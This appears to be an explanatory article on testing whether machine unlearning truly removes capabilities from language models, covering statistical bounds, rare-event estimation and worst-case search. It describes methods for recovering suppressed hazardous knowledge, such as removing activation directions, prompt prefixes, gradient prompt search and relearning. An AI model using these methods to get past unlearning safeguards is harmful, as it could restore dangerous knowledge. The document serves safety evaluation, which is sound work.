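# Random Sampling and Worst-Case Search as Tests That an AI Capability Is Gone

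## What it means to check that a capability is gone

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has some chosen knowledge or skill. Developers have proposed it for removing private data, copyrighted text and information that could help someone build a weapon. Showing that it worked is hard, because a model can stop giving an answer while still being able to produce it. Testers either draw prompts or answers at random and count how often the capability appears, or search deliberately for an input or a change to the model that brings it back. Here, a model has a capability if some input or modest modification can get it to do the task or give the answer, even if it doesn't by default.

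*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested Zephyr-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-choice questions on hazardous biology. Zephyr originally got 64.4% of them right. After an unlearning treatment called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), it got 29.9%, compared with 25% for blind guessing, and it lost only one point on a broad test of general knowledge. From these figures, most people would conclude that the hazardous knowledge is gone from the model.

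Łucki and colleagues then compared the activations of the original and the unlearned model, meaning the numbers that pass from layer to layer as a model runs. For each layer, they computed the average direction in which the two models' activations differed on hazardous questions, and they removed that direction while the unlearned model was answering. They did not change the weights, which are the model's stored parameters. The score went back up to 64.7%.

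### How unlearning works

A developer begins with a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, the data whose influence should stay. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by raising the model's loss on the forget set. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, so raising it makes the right answers improbable. Used alone, gradient ascent tends to badly damage the model, so a common variant minimises −L(F) + L(R), where L(F) and L(R) are the average losses on the forget and retain sets.

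Another unlearning method replaces the answers to the questions in the forget set. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) paired each of these questions with "I do not know the answer" or one of a hundred variants, then trained the model on those pairs with ordinary gradient descent.

RMU belongs to a family of methods that scramble a model's internal representations. In an early version, Li, Pan and colleagues (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024) prompted the model once as a novice in a hazardous subject and once as an expert, and took the difference between its activations in the two cases. They then trained the model so that hazardous text pushed its activations along that difference, and penalised any change in its activations on ordinary Wikipedia text.

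Each of these losses rewards a change in how the model handles forget-set text. Training can produce that change either by erasing a fact or by blocking the model's access to it, so none of the losses measures whether the knowledge is still stored.

### Removal and suppression

A capability has been removed if the knowledge or skill is no longer in the weights, and suppressed if it is still there but normally does not show. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) gives a small, clear example of suppression. Unlearning had made a model much less likely to produce the sentence that names a certain invented author. When the experimenters supplied that sentence up to the name, the model filled in the right one, with a leakage score of 0.9, so the training had mostly suppressed the form of the sentence.

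A model's default answers cannot show which of the two has happened. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses information theory to make this point. The last stage of a model, which turns internal states into words, can become so insensitive to a fact that the output carries almost no information about it. But the internal states still hold a minimum amount of information about the fact, which the last stage cannot lower.

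The boundary is not always sharp. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, puts an intermediate level between the two, at which knowledge is weaker but not entirely gone. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) draws the line differently, counting a capability as erased when no prompt, password or trigger brings it back without an update to the weights. It classes RMU as erasure on that criterion, while accepting that light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge. The criterion is easy to check, but it is hard to reconcile with the Zephyr case, where editing activations restored the whole score while the weights stayed fixed. Łucki and colleagues also raised the same model's score to 53.9% with a prompt prefix, so the problem remains even if editing activations does not count as prompting. The stricter definition, based on what the weights still hold, is therefore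 safer.

### Why one recovery counts for more than many failures

A claim that a capability is gone covers every way of eliciting it, so one method that works refutes the claim. Accordingly, Łucki and colleagues count unlearning as a failure for safety purposes if even one method recovers substantial accuracy, provided that the method leaves the weights unchanged or retrains them only on data with little bearing on the target knowledge. A failed attempt to recover the capability only limits where it could remain within the test's coverage, which is the set of inputs or modifications the result applies to.

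The history of WMDP-Bio illustrates this. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations, and took their near-chance accuracy as a sign that the unlearning method did more than hide the information. They also ran GCG, a gradient-guided search for text to add to a prompt, on one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The original model, Yi-34B, produced the answers within 50 steps, while the unlearned version was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing. These observations were sound, but they covered only one kind of read-out and two questions. Łucki and colleagues' own read-out reached only 31.8% accuracy on the RMU model at its best layer, but the same model scored 64.7% after they removed the right directions.

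Recovering a capability refutes the claim that it is gone only if two conditions are met. The model must score above chance, since guessing gets about a quarter of the answers right on a four-choice test. The attack must also not have supplied the knowledge itself. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) finds this fault in some published recoveries. Feng and colleagues would still conclude that unlearning had failed if a test showed that a model still had a training text memorised, but a negative result would leave the question open.

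### Where a tester can look, and how

A tester can vary four things, and each needs its own kind of access.

| Space | What the tester varies | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled outputs | The random draw: one question, many answers | Ordinary use, preferably with control over the sampling settings |
| Prompts | The wording of the question and any text around it | Ordinary use; search by gradient also needs the weights |
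| Activations | The model's internal numbers while it runs | A copy whose internals the tester can read and edit |
| Weights | The stored parameters | The weight files, or a service that lets customers fine-tune |

Sampled outputs are easy to overlook because benchmarks usually take the most probable token (a word or piece of a word) at every step. This hides any probability that remains on the forgotten answer. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) found that many supposedly forgotten answers resurface when the model samples tokens in proportion to their probability, as deployed systems often do.

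No one can test every possible prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour found with any set of prompts is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. Che and colleagues also note that outsiders can reach a model's activations and weights when a developer publishes the weights or someone leaks them, and a fine-tuning service lets customers change weights they never see.

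Four families of test explore these spaces:

- Random sampling draws prompts, answers or small perturbations, such as paraphrases, from a fixed distribution, without using earlier results to choose the next draw. It yields a rate, and statistics can put confidence bounds around that rate.
- Fuzzing, in the sense used here, adds random noise to a model's weights or activations and watches for changed behaviour. The hope is that suppression is more fragile than the capability beneath it, so that a moderate disturbance breaks the suppression first.
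- Gradient-based search computes how a small change in the prompt, the activations or the weights would alter a loss, and moves in the direction that makes the target answer more probable. Relearning applies it to the weights: the tester briefly fine-tunes an unlearned model to see how fast the ability returns.
- A learned red-teamer is a second model that writes inputs to make the first one fail. It improves through training, or through prompts that report how its earlier attempts went.

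Worst-case search is any procedure that uses feedback to look for the most revealing input or modification. Gradient-based search and learned red-teamers are both examples. The attack on Zephyr also counts, even though it did not follow a gradient, because the testers used a comparison with the original model to choose which directions to remove.

### Average-case and worst-case claims

Write p(x) for the probability that a model, given the prompt x, produces an answer that gives the capability away. A developer who reports that the model "does not leak" may mean either of two things, for some small tolerance ε:

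Average case: the mean of p(x) ≤ ε, for x drawn from a distribution D of prompts.

Worst case: the maximum of p(x) ≤ ε, over every x in a set X.

*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) states its goal as a worst-case bound that holds for any query. The worst-case leak rate can be far higher than the average. Suppose that one prompt in a million leaks every time and the others never do. The mean leak rate is then one in a million, and the maximum is 1. A random sample of a thousand prompts would miss the leak 99.9% of the time.

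For ordinary use, the mean failure probability is what matters. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the number of queries times this mean. A small mean is not necessarily acceptable, since one leak per million queries comes to a hundred leaks a day at a hundred million queries a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports harmful outputs that were rare for a "safe" model but would still occur at the scale of deployment. A modest-sized evaluation can easily miss them, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes the same observation about severe behaviours that few ordinary prompts trigger.

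A hostile user searches for the prompt x with the highest p(x) instead of drawing prompts from D. The user needs to find it only once and can then share it with others. To protect against that user, we need a bound on the maximum p(x), or at least on the highest p(x) that a given amount of searching would find. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a similar limited maximum, the highest p(x) among n queries in deployment, which never decreases as n grows.

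A sensible worst-case claim excludes from the set X any prompts that contain the answer. If X contains every possible string, the claim is false for almost any competent model, because the model can simply repeat an answer given in the prompt. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that models that had never trained on the hazardous material did well on the questions when given a passage containing the answer.

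Someone who holds the weights can change the model as well as the prompt. The relevant figure is then the maximum over both the prompt x and a modification m to the model. m also needs a limit, in training steps or data, because enough further training can teach a model nearly anything.

### Two benchmarks and the retrained control

WMDP-Bio, one of two benchmarks that recur throughout this literature, is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues built with specialists in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Its questions cover knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to or is part of what a weapons maker would need, but Li and colleagues left out the most sensitive items. The usual scoring method counts the letter from A to D with the highest probability under the model as its answer, so a model that would refuse to answer in conversation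 still gets a score. Li and colleagues treat a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but they do not treat a high score as proof of danger, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

For TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers for each, and fine-tuned models on the whole collection. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and keep the rest. Because the facts are invented, a model could have learned them only from the fine-tuning.

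That makes it easy to build a retrained control, a model that had the same training without the forget set. The control's score shows how well a model can do by pure guessing. The control is also the standard for success in the classical definition, which requires the unlearned model to be statistically indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one retrained on the remaining data. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this definition. A control may still answer a forget-set question correctly if the same fact appears elsewhere in the remaining data, and the definition then requires the unlearned model to answer it too.

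Maini and colleagues turned the comparison into a statistical test. For each forget-set question, they divided the average probability the model gives to several false answers by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the true one. They then compared the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with the distribution in the control. A high p-value means only that the test found no difference between the two models, which is weak evidence that they match when the forget set covers just two authors and 40 questions. Even with a forget set that small, none of the four methods they tried produced a p-value above the usual 0.05 threshold.

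Such tests should not aim for a score of zero, because a model that never saw the facts can still guess some of them. Reisizadeh and colleagues scored the most revealing of k sampled answers to each TOFU question, a measure they call leak@k. Their control, retrained without the facts, averaged 0.169 with one answer and 0.622 with the most revealing of 128. It presumably guessed, since some questions, such as which genre an author writes in, have few plausible answers. An unlearned model that scores well below its control has learned to avoid the answer, which does not show that the answer is gone. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that stronger suppression need not mean better removal.

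WMDP-Bio has no exact control, because its questions don't correspond to a defined portion of any model's training data. For this reason, Yoon and colleagues class it as a measure of suppression. People instead compare scores with the 25% expected from blind guessing, but this can make a model seem to have lost more or less hazardous knowledge than it has. After unlearning, Zephyr scored 29.9%, or about 381 right answers, compared with 318 expected from guessing. That gap is about four standard deviations, so the model was still slightly above chance. The extra right answers may not reflect hazardous knowledge, though, because O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%.

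The nearest thing to a control for WMDP-Bio is a set of language models trained from scratch on text filtered to remove hazardous biology. Researchers tested these models on 868 questions, after dropping those that other models could guess from the options alone. The filtered models scored slightly higher than models trained on unfiltered text and then put through circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles activations on hazardous text. When the researchers scored each answer separately instead of showing the options together, the order reversed and the filtered models fell to chance. Their higher multiple-choice scores may have come from biology that slipped through the filter or from questions that still contained shortcuts. In either case, a model can get a very low multiple-choice score because it has stopped handling the questions normally, and a model that never learned the material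 may score higher.

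## What a run of clean random tests proves

Suppose a tester draws n prompts at random, samples one answer to each and finds no leak. Let p be the true leak rate, meaning the chance that one such test gives the capability away. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n come back clean is (1 − p)^n. A high leak rate makes a clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against high rates. By convention, the 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives:

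p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3. After 1,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.3%, so the result is compatible with up to about 3,000 leaks in a million queries.

| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the leak rate | Leaks this allows per million queries | Chance that a behaviour with rate 1 in 100,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 | 99.9% |
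| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 300 | 90.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 30 | 36.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00030% | 3 | 0.005% |

If a behaviour appears on average once in 100,000 queries, a tester who runs 1,000 random tests has a 99% chance of missing it, though it would appear about ten times in every million queries. The tester would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

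The bound holds only if the tests are independent. If a tester samples 100 answers to each of ten prompts, the tester learns a lot about those ten prompts and little about any others. With only ten prompts drawn, up to 26% of all prompts could still leak. If the grader notices only half of the leaks, the bound doubles to about 6/n.

### Repeated attempts

A user who gets a refusal or a wrong answer can ask again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 0.3%, that chance is 26% after 100 attempts and 95% after 1,000. When p is 1 in 100,000, it is 1% after 1,000 attempts and 63% after 100,000.

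This formula needs the leak rate of the prompt that the user repeats, because an average over prompts can mislead. If every prompt leaks 1% of the time, a hundred attempts at each will produce a leak on about 63% of them. If 1% of prompts always leak and the rest never do, the average is the same, but a hundred attempts at each will produce a leak on only 1% of them.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* shows how much repeated sampling can change a test's result. It tested five models trained to refuse harmful requests on 313 such requests, with no tricks added. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most probable answer. When 10,000 answers were sampled per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to only 27.1%. Testing one answer per request therefore gave little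 information about which model would respond harmfully to more requests under repeated sampling.

An automatic judge classified answers as harmful or harmless, and its mistakes also accumulate. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, 63% of requests would show at least one false alarm after 10,000 samples. Leak@k also uses repeated sampling, in its case to test for forgotten answers, and it needs a retrained control for a similar reason.

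### The bound covers only the distribution sampled

After 1,000 clean tests of the model that leaks on only one prompt in a million, the tester correctly reports a leak rate of at most 0.3%. But if users share the bad prompt until it makes up one query in a hundred, the leak rate rises to 1%, more than three times the reported limit.

The bound carries over to a new distribution only if we can limit how much the two distributions differ. If no prompt is more than w times as common in deployment as in the test, the deployment leak rate is at most w times the test leak rate. For w = 1,000 and 1,000 clean tests, the upper bound is 300%, which rules out nothing. Nobody can set a useful limit on w for a hostile user, who may send the same rare prompt repeatedly.

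Even changes made with no hostile intent can greatly alter the rate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, another language model reworded each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% under the worst rewording. The smallest estimates are rough, but direct sampling from the rewordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers sooner.

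### How software testers estimate what they have not seen

Software engineers face a similar problem when they run a program on millions of automatically generated inputs and it never crashes. They also call this fuzzing, but they randomise the program's inputs instead of adding noise to a model's weights. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares this kind of fuzzing to an ecological survey. Each input is like an animal caught in a forest, and the path the input takes through the code is like the animal's species. Ecologists already had methods for estimating how many species a survey had missed.

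One of these methods is the Good-Turing estimator, which The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. It estimates the chance that the next animal caught will belong to a new species by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals caught so far. The estimate should be close because, if one animal is removed at random from the sample, this fraction is exactly the chance that its species is missing from the rest. In fuzzing, if a million inputs have produced 50 paths that appeared only once, the next input has roughly a 1 in 20,000 chance of taking a new path.

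*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) defines residual risk as the chance that the next input triggers a bug when none has appeared so far. If every undiscovered bug counts as an unseen species, this risk is at most the chance of seeing something new. In the example, that chance is well above the 3-in-a-million limit that a clean run already places on bugs, because most new paths are harmless. The estimator still shows how much of the program's behaviour remains untested, and so whether more testing is worthwhile.

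The standard estimate can also be badly wrong, because one input often reaches many pieces of code at once. Lee and Böhme give an imaginary program in which the hundredth input enters a long, rarely used branch. The number of code elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the inputs that reached at least one such element, which gives 3 out of 100, or 0.03. On eight real programs, their version's median error was about a fifth of the standard estimate's.

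The problem is more serious when the testing tool learns from its results. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and modify them, so their chance of finding a particular bug rises over time. Böhme's first study found reasonably low bias even with a fuzzer of this kind. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) concluded that estimators designed for blind sampling substantially underestimate the risk. An engineer who trusted them might stop a campaign that needed to run orders of magnitude longer. For the same reason, a thousand failed attempts by an attacker who learns from each one do not justify the 3/n bound.

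Even a sound estimate of risk applies only to certain attackers. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes residual risk as the chance that an attacker finds a flaw the assessor missed, provided that the attacker has similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer. Developers of unlearned models could state their results with the same kind of condition, but the claim would not cover an attacker with a better method.

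### Why language models have no agreed code coverage

Software testers can measure code coverage by counting how many of a program's branches their tests have reached. Language models run almost the same code for every prompt, so code coverage reveals little about them. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. In its experiments, 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

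Later work found neuron coverage too easy to satisfy. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly every neuron, and reports that faulty behaviour still turned up after coverage was complete. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached the conclusion in its title. Activating each neuron once leaves nearly all combinations of neurons untried, and a suppressed answer may appear only with a particular combination.

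For language models, *RACC* (2026) also objects that most of these measures take too much computation and that harmful outputs depend on a prompt's meaning, which raw neuron activity does not track well. It proposes measuring coverage only over internal representations linked to safety. No standard has emerged, and *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the use of neuron coverage on these models as largely unexplored.

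The Good-Turing estimator works with any set of categories, so it doesn't need code coverage. If a tester samples 1,000 answers to a question about an invented author and 40 names appear exactly once, the next answer has about a 4% chance of containing a new name, which might be the right one. This works for a question with short, distinct answers, but for open-ended text, testers would first have to agree on what counts as a new behaviour.

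### Forecasting the worst prompt

A clean run treats every harmless answer alike, even though one prompt may have had a 1% chance of leaking and another almost none. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Erik Jones and colleagues, makes use of this difference. Let p(x) again be the chance that a sampled answer to the prompt x shows the behaviour. From a small set of m test prompts, the method forecasts the highest p(x) among a much larger number n:

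1. Estimate p(x) for each of the m prompts, and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p(x)). The score rises with p(x).
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, record S, the fraction of test prompts that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to these ten points, log S = aψ + b, where a is negative.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives the score ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a.
5. Convert back to a probability, exp(−exp(−ψₙ)). This is the forecast.

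For example, suppose the line passes through a leak probability of 1 in a million for the top 1% of prompts and 1 in 10,000 for the top 0.1%. On this scale, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent by a third, from 10^−6 for the worst of 100 prompts to 10^−4 for the worst of 1,000, then to about 10^−2.7 for 10,000 and 10^−1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 1,000 prompts would leak in only about 1 in 10,000 attempts, but the forecast for the worst of 100,000 is about 1 in 60.

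The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For a wide range of distributions, the largest of many draws tends towards one of three families, including the Gumbel, whose tail is a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with how regularly a model's loss falls during training, so the case for using it here depends mainly on whether the forecasts succeed.

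The experimenters tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A Claude model without refusal training wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the experimenters removed prompts that gave away a key word of the answer. They divided the rest into test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and into simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They then measured how likely two Claude models and their untuned versions were to produce one specific answer, so they could compare each forecast with the true maximum.

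The straight-line forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, those that missed the factor-of-ten range were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

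A test for one specific sentence can miss the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 full answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a key word. For substances where fewer than ten prompts had produced the key word, they took 500 answers per prompt. They tested only substances for which every prompt in a set of 100 had less than a 50% chance of producing the key word. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. If every sampled answer is still clean, every estimate of p(x) is zero and there is no line to fit. Someone testing an unlearned model would then need token probabilities or far more samples.

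The method also assumes that test prompts and future prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from one pool, and they note that real adversaries may adapt to the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* made similar forecasts from 30% of its 7,725 reworded requests and found that they matched the results for the remaining 70%. But the requests came from only 309 originals. If the split was over individual rewordings, as the description suggests, nearly every request in the 70% shared an original with one in the 30%. These results support forecasts about more of the same traffic, but they provide little evidence about a new kind of attack.

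### Importance sampling

When leaks are too rare to find by chance, a tester can sample from a distribution that makes them more common and then correct for the change. This is importance sampling. If D(x) is the probability of a prompt under the original distribution and Q(x) its probability under the new one, then:

leak rate under D = Σ D(x) p(x) = Σ Q(x) · [D(x)/Q(x)] · p(x)

The tester draws prompts from Q and multiplies each leak by D(x)/Q(x). Suppose the one bad prompt has a probability of one in a million under D and one in a hundred under Q. A thousand draws from Q will contain about ten leaks, each with a weight of one ten-thousandth, so the average over all the draws is about one in a million. A tester sampling from D would need several million draws to find that prompt reliably.

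*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies the same method to answers. It creates a less safe version of each model by shifting its activations in a direction associated with harmful answers, samples from that version, and weights each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. The estimates broadly agreed with those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the weights, and its accuracy depends on the automatic judge.

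Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on prompts using three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of random text, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to establish how often the model ranked each token first. They then chose 256 tokens with rates between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

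Their two importance-sampling methods both use gradients to find inputs that make the target token more likely. One raises the probability of helpful tokens at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, with steps adapted from GCG, the prompt search that Li and colleagues ran on their unlearned model. Both beat the alternatives, and the random walk did better on the larger models, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. The targets were single tokens in small models, a much simpler case than a hazardous answer. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, extended rare-event methods to whole passages, though only for a small model of children's stories, and they consider the field to be at an early stage.

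Importance sampling connects random sampling with worst-case search. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can supply the distribution Q, as long as the tester can calculate the weights. The search finds the leaks, and the tester uses the weights to estimate how common they are in ordinary use. But if the search finds nothing, the estimate is zero even if a leak exists. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran both of Wu and Hilton's search methods on the same models and found that the estimates often fell to zero for the rarest tokens.

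We can, in principle, estimate a probability without finding an example. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but if we treat the outputs as random, each has a probability of about 1 in 2^256. Their own method of this kind splits each of n recorded activations into two parts and recombines the parts in every possible way to produce n² artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would yield the target token. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

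Parulekar and Liu also tried breaking a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event can be treated as six successive steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. Their algorithm starts with a population of activations, discards those furthest from producing the target token, copies and slightly alters the rest, and repeats. It multiplies the shares that survive each round to estimate the event's probability. Recombining activations usually gave estimates that were too high, and this algorithm's estimates tended to be closer to the truth.

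However, the recombination method performed better when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates. A developer who wants to show that a capability is gone has reason to use that kind of penalty, since an estimate that is too low could lead them to release a model that still leaks.

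## Why random noise misses worst-case directions, and when search fails too

Fuzzing adds random noise to a model's activations or weights. This noise usually affects the model's answers far less than a change of the same size in a well-chosen direction, and the gap grows as the tester disturbs more values.

Let s be a score that rises as the model gets closer to the target answer, such as the logarithm of that answer's probability. Let x be the d numbers that the tester disturbs, and δ the change to them. If the change is small enough, the score is roughly linear:

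s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + g·δ

Here g is the gradient, which lists how steeply the score rises as each number increases. The product g·δ equals ‖g‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ, where the bars denote length and θ is the angle between g and δ. A change of length r therefore raises the score most when δ points along g, and the gain is then r‖g‖.

In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to g. To see why, choose d perpendicular axes, with the first along g, and take a random direction of length 1. The squares of its d components add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. The component along g, which is cos θ, is therefore typically about 1/√d in size, and it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. This gives:

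Worst-case change: r‖g‖

Typical random change: r‖g‖/√d

In Zephyr-7B, each layer passes on d = 4,096 numbers per token. Random noise in those numbers typically has 1/√d, or 1/64, of the effect of the worst change of the same length. If θ is the angle between the noise and the worst change, the chance that cos θ reaches some positive value t is at most exp(−dt²/2). The chance that the noise has even half the worst-case effect (t = 1/2) is therefore below exp(−512), or about 1 in 10^222.

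Repeating the test with more random directions helps very little. The best of a million would typically get about 8% of the way, and the best of a billion about 10%. Feedback helps much more. If the score is exactly linear, a tester can calculate the gradient from 4,097 measurements, one at the start and one after separately changing each of the 4,096 numbers.

Łucki and colleagues found directions by comparing Zephyr with the original model, and restored Zephyr's score by removing them. Removing a random direction from an activation would, on average, have removed only 1/4,096 of the activation's component along the right direction.

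Testers usually set the amount of noise added to each number rather than the total length of the noise. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each of d numbers has a total length of about σ√d, but it typically moves a linear score with gradient g by about σ‖g‖, the same as a targeted change of length σ.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a version of this result for the distance an image must move before a classifier changes its label. For a linear classifier, the distance in a random direction is, with high probability, √d times the shortest distance, up to constants that do not depend on d.

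For other classifiers, the proof assumes that the boundary between each pair of nearby classes is smooth and almost flat. Specifically, the boundary's curvature times the shortest distance to it must be less than a small constant divided by d. The condition is strict because a random push travels √d times that shortest distance, and over that length even a slight curve can bring the boundary much closer or take it much further away.

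The theorem also covers searches limited to combinations of m randomly chosen directions. The required distance is √(d/m) times the shortest one. With 1% of the directions, the required distance is only ten times that of an unrestricted search, however large d is. Fawzi and colleagues checked this on four combinations of network and image dataset, using 1,000 images for each. When the search used between 1% and 25% of the directions, the average distances were within 10% of the prediction. For a single random direction, the formula gives √d, which was about 400 for their largest images.

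These were image classifiers, and the flatness condition may not hold inside a language model. The √d figure is therefore a good guide for small disturbances but not for large ones, which can push a model into a region where the original gradient no longer applies.

### When random noise works

Noise is more useful if many directions bring the capability back. Suppose that any large enough change within some k-dimensional subspace would do so. A random change of length r typically has a component of length r√(k/d) in that subspace, so for d = 4,096:

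| Number of effective dimensions, k | Share of a random change's length that counts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/64 |
| 16 | 1/16 |
| 256 | 1/4 |
| 1,024 | 1/2 |

A linear score cannot behave like this, because it has a single best direction and moving the opposite way lowers the score. The score has to rise in every direction within the subspace, as it might if the change only had to disrupt something.

Fuzzing relies on noise disrupting the suppression more easily than the capability. For example, suppose that suppression fails when noise pushes the activations at least one unit in a certain direction, and the capability fails when noise pushes them at least four units in another, perpendicular direction. Gaussian noise with σ = 2 would break the suppression in 31% of runs and leave the capability working in 98%, so about 30% of runs would reveal the capability. If we swap the two thresholds, only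 1.6% would.

The amount of noise also matters. With σ = 0.2, the suppression in the first example would break in only about one run in 3.5 million. With very large σ, the capability would fail in nearly half of the runs, and a real model would probably stop producing sensible text. A tester therefore has to try a range of noise levels, and finding no capability may mean only that suppression and capability break at similar levels. The same reasoning applies to quantization, which rounds a model's weights without targeting the suppression.

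### How random samples can give a worst-case guarantee

In one case, random noise does protect against the worst direction, but only if the model keeps using the noise after testing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier f into a smoothed one:

1. Make many copies of the input x and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
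2. Classify every copy with f, and return the most common class.
3. Calculate p, a lower confidence bound on the probability that f assigns a noisy copy to that class.
4. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every change to x shorter than R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If p is 97.7%, R is 2σ. The guarantee covers every direction, including those a gradient-based search would find.

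The guarantee holds because moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, so a small move cannot change the vote much. Cohen and colleagues prove that the worst possible f has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Even for that f, the leading class keeps a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This bound stays above one half until ‖δ‖ reaches R.

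The theorem requires Gaussian noise but holds for any f, including a network of any size. Cohen and colleagues also show that no larger bound can be proved from p alone, because some classifier consistent with p changes its answer just beyond R.

The required sample size grows quickly with the radius R. If every noisy copy gets the same class, the formula gives a radius of 1.5σ from 100 copies, 3.2σ from 10,000 and 3.8σ from 100,000, with 99.9% confidence. The noise is much longer, about 64σ when d = 4,096. Random samples can therefore rule out a bad direction, but only over a distance much shorter than the length of the noise.

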